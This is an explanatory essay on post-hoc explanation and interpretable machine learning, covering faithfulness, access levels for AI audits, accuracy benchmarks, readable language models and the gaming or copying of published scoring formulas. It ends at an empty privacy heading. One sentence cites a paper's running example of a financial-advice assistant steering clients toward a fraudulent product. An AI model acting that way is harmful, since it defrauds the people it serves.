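# When post-hoc explanation is needed: closed, partly open and unknown-feature AI systems

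## What post-hoc explanation is and what can be hidden from the person explaining

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI system's behaviour that someone produces after training, using a procedure separate from the system. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, which are functions that take in features (facts about a case, such as an applicant's income) and return an output such as a score, a label or a piece of text. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the features affect the output, by fitting them to examples called the training data. Banks, courts and hospitals use such models to make decisions about people, who often want to know the reasons for a decision. Sometimes a person can find these by reading the model. When nobody can, because the model is too large or its owner keeps it private, a post-hoc explanation is needed.

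An interpretable model's own structure shows a person how it reaches each output. Examples include a short list of if-then rules and a sum of curves with one curve per feature. There is no all-purpose test for interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes interpretable models as restricted in form so that they are useful to someone or respect what people know about the subject, such as that a risk score should only rise as some quantity rises. Rudin adds that the right restriction differs from field to field.

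A model's type does not determine whether a person can understand it. Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* discusses a strict standard called simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the inputs and parameters and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. A linear model with enough terms fails this standard, and a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A looser standard, decomposability, requires only that each part of the model, including the inputs, have a plain meaning. A short formula built on anonymous features therefore fails it.

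An invented lender gives a case small enough to hold in the head. It scores each applicant with the formula

score = 50 + 20A + 10B + 20AB − 30C

and approves at 75 or more. A stands for a stable income, B for being an existing customer, and C for an address in an area that the lender marks as high-risk. Each is 1 if true and 0 if not, so the term 20AB adds its 20 points only for an existing customer with a stable income. There are eight possible applicants.

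| A (stable income) | B (existing customer) | C (high-risk area) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |

According to Lipton's essay, the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and gives interpretability as a reason.

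Anyone who has the lender's formula can read it, so post-hoc explanation is for people who don't have it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for language-processing models, lists among its advantages that it works on a model already in use and doesn't affect the model's performance. A court or a bank supervisor can therefore ask for an explanation after something has gone wrong. An explanation may be local, covering a single output (why did this applicant score 40?), or global, covering the whole model. It is often a surrogate model, which is a simpler, readable model fitted to the outputs of the original. Post-hoc methods also work on models that are already readable, so someone who has the lender's formula can check an outsider's explanation against it.

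### Faithfulness

That comparison measures faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce sensible-sounding reasons, with no guarantee that the model used any of them. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none if a judge relies on it when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

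Testing whether explanations help people doesn't show whether they describe how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights because the nicer-looking ones accompany correct answers. Yet the highlights would carry no information about how the model reached any answer.

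Matching a model's outputs does not show which features the model uses either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an approximation can use race to reproduce many of the scores even if COMPAS itself uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations.

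Rudin concludes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that any explanation is an approximation and so loses something. They therefore ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or region of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. They also hold readable models to the same standard. Researchers had treated attention weights, numbers inside a language model that indicate how strongly it draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on that reading. Rudin's argument is strongest where a readable model would do the job just as well, but a graded standard is the only usable one where no such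 model exists.

### Opacity from complexity and opacity from secrecy

Rudin's paper also divides black boxes into functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and proprietary functions, which may be quite simple. A large language model whose parameters anyone can download is opaque only because it has far too many of them to follow. If the invented lender keeps its formula secret, secrecy is the only cause of its opacity. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, add that a secret system may be perfectly transparent to the people who built it, while an overly complex one is opaque to them as well. They treat opacity as a matter of degree that depends on who is looking and what that person already knows.

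Complexity and secrecy leave an investigator with different problems. If a model is complicated but open, the investigator knows its input variables and the general form of its function, and can try to take it apart piece by piece. An investigator may not even be allowed to send a test case to a secret model, however simple it is. Rudin cites evidence that COMPAS is secret but not complicated.

Many systems are both secret and too complex to read. Commercial language models available only through an API, a channel for sending inputs and receiving outputs, are too large to read, and their owners also withhold the parameters. Secrecy can also lead to complexity, because outsiders may work out a secret model with very few terms from its outputs, which gives the owner a reason to make it more elaborate than the task requires. Still, a remedy for one problem doesn't solve the other. Disclosure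 would make the lender's formula readable but not a network with billions of parameters, and a method for summarising huge functions doesn't help someone who isn't allowed to run them.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses terms from security and software testing to describe an investigator's access to a model. With black-box access, the investigator can only submit inputs and see outputs. At the lender, that would mean inventing applicants, submitting their details and recording the scores. With white-box access, the investigator can inspect and run the model with its parameters, its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output) and its gradients (how far the output shifts when an input or a parameter changes slightly). Casper and colleagues also include fine-tuning the model,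 which means training it further.

They also coined the term outside-the-box access for material about how people made and use the system: training data, source code, documentation, and the results of the developer's own tests. This material can be as brief as a model card, which is a high-level summary sheet, or as detailed as a full record of training. It is also independent of any access to the model, so a regulator could read every development file the lender has without ever running the scoring system.

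Records-only access, in which the investigator has a fixed set of past inputs and outputs and cannot submit new ones, deserves its own name. A journalist with a leaked file of loan decisions is in this position. Existing definitions tend to include it in black-box access. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, describes a black-box attacker as someone who "might have query access", so the term also covers someone who has none. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that LIME and SHAP, the two most common explanation methods, by default need about 5,000 and 500 new outputs respectively for each prediction they explain, which someone with only records cannot obtain. The standard workaround is to train a mimic model on the recorded outputs and query it instead of the system. The resulting explanation describes the mimic model, and it applies to the real system only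 as far as the two work alike.

The term "gray-box" is loosely defined in software testing, where this does no harm. NIST's glossary entry for *gray box testing* requires only some knowledge of the internal structure of the thing being tested. In AI, different authors have used different definitions of what counts as "some knowledge".

For Casper and colleagues, gray-box access means a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as some activations, or the sampling probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses the term in nearly the opposite sense. It covers investigations after an incident, where a gray-box investigator has the logs, the prompts, the documents the system retrieved and the record of its actions, but not the parameters or the training data. The typical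 case is a company that deploys another firm's model, like the one in the paper's running example, whose financial-advice assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. Casper and colleagues would say that an investigator with every log but no view of the internals has black-box access plus some outside-the-box material.

Papers also differ on where gray-box access begins and ends. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definitions of Casper and colleagues, but counts fine-tuning on one's own data as gray-box, where the earlier paper requires white-box access or its near equivalent. It also classes chain-of-thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, as black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published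 the same month, classes it as gray-box. Stephen Casper co-authored all three papers, so the differences seem to reflect boundaries that nobody has needed to settle rather than a dispute.

Sources also classify access to training data differently. Brundage and colleagues, like Dehghantanha and Homayoun, include it in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues include it in outside-the-box access. NIST's gray-box attackers include one who knows the model and all its parameters but not the training data. Under the 2024 definitions, that attacker has white-box access.

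Some writers use the colour terms to describe how readable a model is, rather than how much access someone has to it. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) calls readable models "white-box" and those between readable and unreadable "gray-box". A linear model can therefore change from white-box to gray-box as it gains features, even if access to it stays the same.

The safest definition of gray-box access is the broad one, that the investigator sees some of the inside or surroundings of a system but not all of it. Such a broad term conveys little by itself, so anyone who reports a gray-box finding should list what they had access to. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that real access is often fragmentary, with parameters but no training data, or logs but no system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer gives a language model), and they offer their categories as shorthand.

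### What each absence rules out

For explanation, then, the missing item matters more than the label.

| Hidden from the investigator | Kinds of explanation this rules out |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Reading the model directly; explanations computed from gradients; study of activations and internal mechanisms |
| The ability to query | Explanations that change an input and record how the output responds, including LIME, SHAP and a search for the change that would have reversed a decision |
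| Input features | A complete account of what the system used; any direct test of the hidden feature |
| Training data | Tracing an output to the examples that shaped it; tracing a fault to errors or bias in the data |

The first row doesn't always apply, because gradient methods need a computation on the parameters but the investigator doesn't have to hold a copy of them. Casper and colleagues describe de facto white-box access, in which outsiders can run any analysis on the system indirectly, for instance through a specially built API, but cannot copy its parameters. An owner worried about theft can therefore permit much more than queries. The second row applies only to people who don't have the model, since anyone who can run it can query it as often as their resources allow.

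Missing features are the most dangerous gap in an investigator's knowledge, because explanation methods still run without them. An investigator who doesn't know about the lender's high-risk areas can vary income and customer status, collect scores and produce a neat explanation based on those two features, and nothing in the procedure will show that anything is missing.

Even complete access to a model does not make up for missing training data. Influence functions estimate which training examples pushed a model toward a given output. They need both the training data and the gradients, according to the survey by Madsen and colleagues, so withholding either one blocks their use. The same limit applies to a model simple enough to read. Someone reading the lender's formula can see that it subtracts 30 points for an address in a high-risk area, but would need the lender's data to check whether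 past defaults in those areas justified that penalty, or any penalty.

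## When an interpretable model performs too poorly to use

The invented lender can read its own formula. If it replaced the formula with a large neural network that predicted repayment better, nobody could read the new model, and a rejected applicant who wanted reasons would depend on a post-hoc explanation. Poor performance justifies the switch only if the lender has tried a readable model, tuned as carefully as the network, and the accuracy lost by keeping the readable model would do more harm than losing the ability to read it.

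In a study by Hand, simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of datasets. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites this among several counterexamples to what it describes as a common belief, that complex models always predict better. The paper recommends starting with linear models or decision trees, moving to more complex models gradually, and measuring performance along the way.

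A disappointing first attempt is weak evidence that readable models can't do the job. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a readable model can be much harder to build than an opaque one. For instance, finding the best small decision tree can be computationally very hard, and it may take several rounds with experts to decide what "readable" should mean for the problem.

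The harms from lower accuracy and from lost readability differ from one use to the next. For the lender, lower accuracy means more defaults and more refusals of people who would have repaid. Losing readability makes it harder to find bias, spot mistyped inputs, and notice that the applicants have changed since training. COMPAS, the secret tool for predicting reoffending, can take more than 130 variables, and typing errors in them have affected what happened to defendants. Rudin and colleagues accept that some uses don't need a readable model, such as advertising, where little is at stake, and outlining the chambers of the heart in a scan, where a doctor can check the result. In such cases even a small gain in accuracy may justify using an unreadable model.

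### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

Rudin and colleagues hold that nobody has shown a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This is surprising at first, because a restriction seems only able to hurt. They describe the training of a readable model as a search for the function that minimises

average error on the data + C × complexity penalty,

sometimes with hard limits as well, such as a maximum number of rules. The constant C sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for simplicity. A search over fewer functions can never fit the training data better than a search over all of them. At best it can tie.

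Part of their reply is that, outside benchmarks, developers don't train a model just once on fixed data. They check what the model does, repair the data or the measure of success when something is wrong, and train again. A readable model makes faults easier to see, and repairing them can raise accuracy by more than the restriction to readable models lowers it. Their example of needless complexity is COMPAS, which seems to be no more accurate than a very sparse decision tree with a couple of variables.

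The rest of the reply concerns ties. For many problems a large number of different models predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within some small tolerance of the best:

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + tolerance.

If that set is large and varied, it is more likely to contain a model that a person can read. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Semenova and others for this step. It is a claim about likelihood, so the only way to know whether a particular problem has a readable model in its Rashomon set is to look for one. (The same variety causes trouble for anyone explaining a system from its records, because mimic models that fit the records equally well can disagree about the reasons.)

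Simple models are more likely to belong to the set when outcomes depend partly on luck, as the lender example shows. The lender's formula approves only existing customers with a stable income who live outside the high-risk areas. Suppose it predicts perfectly, so everyone it approves would repay and everyone it rejects would default. A shorter rule that ignores the area would also approve existing customers with a stable income inside the high-risk areas. If those customers make up 10% of applicants, the shorter rule has an error rate of 10%, compared with zero for the formula.

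If chance events, such as an illness or an inheritance, reverse 30% of the outcomes at random, the formula misclassifies 30% of applicants. The shorter rule misclassifies 30% of the nine-tenths of applicants on whom it agrees with the formula and 70% of the rest, for a total of 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34%. The gap therefore falls from 10 points to 4. In general, if two rules disagree on a share d of cases, chance reverses a share r of outcomes, and the better rule would otherwise be perfect, the gap is d(1 − 2r). With a tolerance of 5 points, the shorter rule belongs to the Rashomon set when chance reverses 30% of outcomes, but not when it reverses none.

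The arithmetic leaves out another effect of noise, overfitting. When data is limited, a flexible model is more likely than a simple one to fit noise as if it were a pattern. Lending, medicine and criminal justice all produce tables of meaningful features with noisy outcomes, so they are good places to look for a simple model. Where the inputs largely determine the outcomes, this argument gives much less reason to expect a simple model to perform well.

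Rudin and colleagues concede one trade-off, between sparsity and accuracy. A model with fewer features, rules or terms is almost always somewhat less accurate, especially when it becomes extremely small. But they deny that sparsity and interpretability are the same thing. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large a model can grow before people can no longer read it.

### Additive models

The strongest readable competitors on tables of data are generalised additive models. These work out a separate contribution from each feature and add the contributions up. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives the formula as

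g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ).

Here x₁ to xₘ are the features, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that training fits to one feature. For a quantity such as a price, g(y) is the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. To explain one prediction, a person reads the height of each curve at that applicant's value and adds the heights. The curves can bend in any way, so an additive model, unlike a linear one, can represent a risk that rises with age and then levels off.

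A plain additive model can't represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature. Many versions therefore add a term fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for each of some chosen pairs of features, which a reader can view as a contour map. The lender's formula is a small model of this kind, with a constant of 50, single-feature contributions of 20A, 10B and −30C, and one pair term, 20AB.

Dropping the pair term shows what it does. If all eight possible applicants count equally, the closest purely additive formula, by squared error, is

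45 + 30A + 20B − 30C,

which misses every score by exactly 5 points. A new customer with a stable income outside the high-risk areas now scores 75 instead of 70, and so gets a loan that the lender would refuse. Raising the cut-off to 80 puts all eight decisions right again but leaves the scores wrong. Whether a plain additive model is good enough can thus depend on whether the user needs the scores or only the decisions.

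The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is an additive model that builds its curves for single features and surfaces for pairs of features from boosted decision trees, which are many small trees fitted in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Koike objects that EBMs are called readable but often aren't in practice. By default, the standard software adds five surfaces per feature, so a model with 20 features would have 20 curves and 100 surfaces. Koike trained an EBM with far fewer pairs than the default to predict which Titanic passengers survived, and still found the curves for age and fare too irregular to show a clear trend.

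Koike's alternative allows each component only one smooth hill or valley over two features. With 15 components, it predicted about as well as additive models without pair terms on six datasets, and on some of those datasets it came close to the models with pair terms. Accuracy generally improved as Koike added components. So even among additive models, predicting better tends to mean giving a person more to inspect. A person could in principle read the whole of an EBM scored on a benchmark, but a version that a busy loan officer would actually read may do worse.

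### How additive models compare with the leaders

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran the most useful test of the gap. They examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51, excluding duplicates, artificial data, tables derived from images or text, and datasets with fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 training examples. They compared 16 models, including EBM, two simple baselines, and several foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance and then applied to new tables.

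The comparison was fair to EBM, the interpretable model. The team tested EBM, like most of the other models, with its default settings and 200 random alternatives, and EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search. The team also tested ensembles, which average the predictions of several tuned versions of the same model.

TabArena ranks models with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. A 400-point lead means a model should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings is fixed at 1000. The leaderboard has changed since the paper came out, and Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the June 2026 version.

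| Model | Elo in the 2025 paper | Elo in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1569 (RealMLP, a neural network) | 1673 (TabPFN-3, a foundation model) |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 1532 | 1433 |
| EBM | 1292 | 1272 |
| Linear model | 919 | 962 |

Ratings depend on which models are competing, so the gaps within a column mean more than changes across a row. In 2025 the leader was 277 points ahead of EBM, which corresponds to beating it on about 83% of datasets. By June 2026 the lead was 401 points, or about 91%. EBM's ratings are for ensembles. A single tuned configuration, which is closer to something a person could read, was rated 1236 in the 2025 results.

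These figures contradict Rudin and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that neural networks generally have no advantage on tabular data and that logistic regression is often difficult to beat. Neural networks now lead, and linear models are far behind. But Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model that loses narrowly on every dataset gets the same rating as one that loses badly on every dataset. Erickson and colleagues also report results for each dataset, and the size of the gap varies enormously between datasets.

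| What the model predicts | Measure | Linear model | EBM | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial distress of borrowers | AUC, higher is better | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Default on credit cards | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Repayment of home-equity credit | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | AUC | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.981 |
| Health risk in pregnancy | Log loss, lower is better | 0.784 | 0.557 | 0.405 |
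| Diamond prices | Typical error, lower is better | 1144 | 612 | 510 |
| Noise from a wing section | Typical error | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 |
| A property of protein structures | Typical error | 5.14 | 4.23 | 2.91 |

AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5. On the credit-card data, the best model would rank 788 out of 1,000 such pairs correctly, EBM 784 and a linear model 745. EBM therefore closes about nine-tenths of the gap between the linear model and the best one. A lender with data like this would struggle to show that a readable model performs too poorly to use. The extra four pairs in a thousand may be worth a significant amount of money to a very large bank, but it would have to weigh that against the drawbacks of making decisions it can't read.

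On the wing data, however, EBM's typical error is about 80% larger than the best model's, and on the protein data it is 45% larger. The argument about noise probably explains this, since physics determines the sound of a wing section, with little random variation. An engineer who needs precise predictions of that sound has a good case for using the opaque model.

However, knowing the subject isn't enough to predict the gap. The pregnancy data concerns a medical decision about people, where reasons matter a great deal, yet EBM does much worse than the best model on log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. Across all 51 datasets, the best method for each dataset had an error that was on average 14.4% lower than EBM's. It was also 6.4% lower than that of RealMLP, the top-ranked model, because no single model is best on every dataset.

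The benchmark leaves out the stage of work where Rudin and colleagues expect readable models to gain. Erickson and colleagues used the datasets as they found them, without feature engineering (making new features from existing ones), and they acknowledge that feature engineering could change the ranking. They also kept only data that can sensibly be split at random between training and testing, but a lender's future applicants are not a random sample of its past ones. TabArena has since added leaderboards for data outside that restriction.

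In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) describe a study of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though they note that it covered a narrow selection of datasets. In that study, EBM was among the additive models that no rival beat on both measures. This result fits the credit data in TabArena well but the protein data badly, as one would expect if the trade-off depends on the problem.

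Billa and colleagues' own study was much larger, with 16 readable methods and 216 datasets. They compared readable models only with one another, so their results don't measure the gap to opaque models. For numerical targets, EBM and symbolic regression (a search for a short mathematical formula) were usually best, and the characteristics of a dataset reliably predicted which method would do best. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently best, and no characteristic they measured helped to choose one. A lender predicting default therefore has to try several kinds of readable model before it can fairly say that readable models fail. This takes time, because methods that search explicitly for a small model took significantly longer to train.

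### Language models

Text, images and sound are harder for readable models because a single word or pixel means little by itself. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on such data, but argue that in computer vision, networks designed to be partly readable have matched the accuracy of ordinary ones. Nobody has built a rule list or a sum of curves that writes essays or computer programs, so all attempts at readable language models have tried to make the network itself easier to read.

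In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made transformers easier to interpret by removing connections. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, normally links each internal unit to many others. The team trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest connection weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left. A unit with few connections has less opportunity to take part in many unrelated calculations at once.

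To find out whether the result was easier to read, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they searched for the smallest set of units, called a circuit, that could still do the task when they froze every other unit at its average value. When the models performed equally well overall, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense ones.

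One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a person can follow every step. Early in the network, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier in the text) uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the point where the quotation must close.

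It is less certain how faithfully these circuits describe the whole model. The search rewards small circuits that get the right answer, whether or not they get it the way the whole model does. It also tests them with nearly all the other units frozen, which never happens when the whole model runs. When Gao and colleagues deleted the circuits and left everything else running, performance on the tasks collapsed. This shows that the model needs those units, but not that they interact in the same way when the other units are active.

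A test on another circuit is more persuasive. The correct way to close a list in Python depends on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit detects this by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If the complete model works that way too, a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model did make these mistakes when the team gave it long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Because the failure was surprising, predicting it correctly is some evidence for the explanation. But the team examined only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and needed about a day of a researcher's time for each.

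Performance is the larger obstacle. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights made it easier to read but worse at predicting code. Larger models combined readability and performance better, but the team has not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match frontier models, the most capable models of their time. They also want to use a sparse model to help explain an existing dense one, by training the sparse model alongside a set of translators between the two models' activations. This would be a post-hoc explanation, and their results so far are preliminary.

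The company Guide Labs reports a more encouraging result from a different design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) after another, but Steerling-8B generates text by filling in blanks a block at a time. Just before the output, it passes everything through a layer of named concepts.

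1. The team extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to mark which concepts occur in each chunk of the training text.
2. The transformer reads the text and produces a hidden state at each position, a long list of numbers that summarises the token there and its context. This stage is an ordinary opaque network.
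3. The concept layer turns the hidden state into a sum, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + u. Each v is a list of numbers that stands for one named concept, and each a is the strength of that concept at this position. The remainder u holds whatever the named concepts leave out.
4. The final layer gives every possible token a score by multiplying the sum by that token's weights. Multiplying a sum is the same as multiplying each part and adding the results, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per concept and one from u.

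To use invented numbers, a token with a score of 6 might get 3 from a concept such as "personal finance", 1 from "formal tone" and 2 from the remainder. Users can turn down a concept's strength and see what the model writes instead. They can also trace an output back to the input text and to the training data.

The remainder exists because no fixed list of concepts can cover everything a text generator needs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues take the idea from earlier concept-based generators, in which an extra penalty during training pushes the unnamed part to carry different information from the named concepts. The remainder limits what readers can learn from the explanation. In the invented example, a third of the score comes from the unnamed part, and if the decisive reason for an output lies there, the breakdown will add up exactly but omit that reason.

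The exact split also covers only the last stage, so a reader can see that "personal finance" contributed 3 points, but not how the transformer calculated that concept's strength. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can understand, from partially interpretable ones. Steerling-8B is partially interpretable. A bank that used it to assess loan applications would still need another method to explain how the transformer calculated the concept strengths for each application.

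Madsen, Ismail and colleagues measured how much the concept layer reduces performance by training models with and without it, in two architectures and across a roughly 1,000-fold range of computation. They report a small reduction that stayed fixed as the models grew. The larger models were also easier to interpret by the team's measures. They predicted the concepts more accurately, separated named from unnamed information more cleanly, and relied more on the concepts for their output. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, and the team calculates that it would make up less than 1% of a frontier model.

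The team also compared Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size, which were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of theirs. The models differ in training data and design as well as in computation, so this gap doesn't show how much interpretability reduces performance. More training might or might not close it. The comparison of models with and without the concept layer is better evidence of interpretability's effect on performance, because the team could hold more of the other conditions equal.

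Neither comparison includes frontier models. A trend that holds over a factor of 1,000 in computation may continue, but frontier models lie far beyond the largest model in the experiment. The sweep also measured only how well models predict text, not whether a concept layer interferes with the long chains of reasoning and tool use for which people want the strongest models. A model that performs close to others with 8 billion parameters may still be far behind the best available. If a model of that size can handle a task, such as sorting customer letters by topic, a developer can now test a partly readable language model in the same way as any other candidate. No readable model is available for tasks that only a frontier model can do, so any explanation has to be post-hoc.

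## When security keeps a model closed, and what the law still requires

An owner may refuse to show outsiders a model that predicts well and that its own staff can read. The invented lender, for instance, could keep using its formula without publishing it. Owners who do this usually argue that applicants would game a published model, rivals would copy it, criminals would use it to avoid detection, or it would expose the people in its training data. All of these can happen, but they are mostly reasons to keep a model private, which an owner can do and still understand the model.

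### Gaming

An applicant with a stable income, no account at the lender and an address outside the high-risk areas (A = 1, B = 0, C = 0) scores 70, five points short of approval. If the applicant knows the formula, they can open an account, which adds 10 points for being a customer and 20 for being a customer with a stable income, and raises the score to 100. Opening the account does not make the applicant more likely to repay. If existing customers repaid more often because the lender had watched their accounts for years, a day-old account does not help predict repayment, and the formula becomes less accurate as more people learn it.

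Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, studied this problem as a game. Their opening example is a school that learns that pupils from homes with many books do better, and uses the number of books to decide admissions. Parents can then buy an attic full of books that nobody will read. In the game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives every possible set of features x either 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A player called Contestant sees f and may change x to some other set of features y, at a cost c(x, y) that both players know. Contestant chooses the y that maximises

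f(y) − c(x, y).

Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. A rejected applicant therefore changes features only if they can be accepted at a cost below 2, and an accepted applicant changes nothing. Jury's payoff is the share of applicants who get the right decision for their original features.

Suppose opening an account costs 0.1 in these units, and finding a stable job or moving house costs more than 2. The applicant who scores 70 will open an account. No other new customer will, because an account would raise their scores only to 60, 30 or 70. But the lender can no longer tell the applicants who have just opened accounts from established customers with stable incomes. Suppose also that the newcomers make up 10% of applicants and the established customers 30%, and that the formula used to be right about all of them. The lender can now either accept everyone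 who looks like a good customer and be wrong about 10% of applicants, or reject them all and be wrong about 30%.

Jury can do better by planning for the response. Suppose books cost 0.1 each and the school wants pupils from homes with at least 100. A family will buy up to 19 books to get a child admitted, since 20 would cost the full 2, so the school should publish a threshold of 119. Families with 100 books will buy the missing 19, families with 99 won't, and the school will admit exactly the pupils it wanted. But every family with 100 to 118 books has to buy some that it doesn't need.

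Hardt and colleagues proved that planning of this sort works for a whole class of costs, which they call separable:

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)).

Here c₂ depends only on where the applicant ends up and c₁ only on where the applicant started, as when a family with 50 books pays for the 50 more that would bring it to 100. For separable costs, their algorithm learns from labelled examples and gets as close as one likes to the best result that any published classifier could achieve. For costs in general, the problem is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect to find an efficient method that always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false, no efficient method always finds even a local optimum, which is a classifier that no small change would improve. But these hardness results concern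 the worst case. The lender has eight types of applicant and so only 256 possible rules, and a computer could try them all.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They set the costs to reflect roughly how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each attribute of a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, is expensive because the spammer sent the message to spread that link. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming, and even when their cost estimates were far off. Hybrids of the two classifiers often combined good accuracy with good resistance to gaming.

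They don't regard secrecy as a robust defence, because information about a classifier can leak and outsiders can often learn about it from its decisions. But they accept that in some cases their analysis may show that good performance depends on secrecy. The lender seems to be such a case as long as it uses only its three features, since the secret formula makes no errors and the best published rule misjudges 10% of applicants.

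The lender could also change the features or check them. Having been a customer for two years would be much harder to game than having an account, because it takes two years to achieve. Checking helps with features that people can lie about, such as an address. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) concerns this remedy, which it calls audit risk. In the units of the game, if the lender checks one address in 20 and the penalty for lying is 40, a lie carries an expected penalty of 2 and is no longer worth telling. Gaming is therefore mainly an argument against features that people can change easily without becoming better borrowers. If the published formula persuades someone to find a stable job, the lender gains a customer who is more likely to repay.

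### Copying

The lender's formula has five parameters, so a rival who knew its general form could recover it from five invented applicants.

| Applicant (A, B, C) | Score | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 50 | The constant is 50 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 70 | A stable income adds 20 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 60 | Being a customer adds 10 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 100 | The combination adds another 20 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 20 | A high-risk area subtracts 30 |

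A rival who didn't know the form would need all eight applicants to be sure. That is still very few, but the gap widens quickly as features are added. With 20 yes-or-no features, a formula with a constant, a term for each feature and a term for each pair has 211 parameters, while there are more than a million possible applicants. Knowing the form of a readable model can therefore make it very easy to copy.

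The lender can make copying harder by announcing decisions instead of scores. A rival could learn from eight decisions that the lender approves only existing customers outside the high-risk areas who have a stable income. The rival could not work out the five parameters, because many different formulas lead to the same decisions, but it could still imitate the lender's policy exactly.

An owner can slow down someone trying to copy a model by limiting how many queries each person can send and how much detail each answer contains. These limits don't make the model more complicated, so it stays just as easy for the owner to read.

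### Privacy

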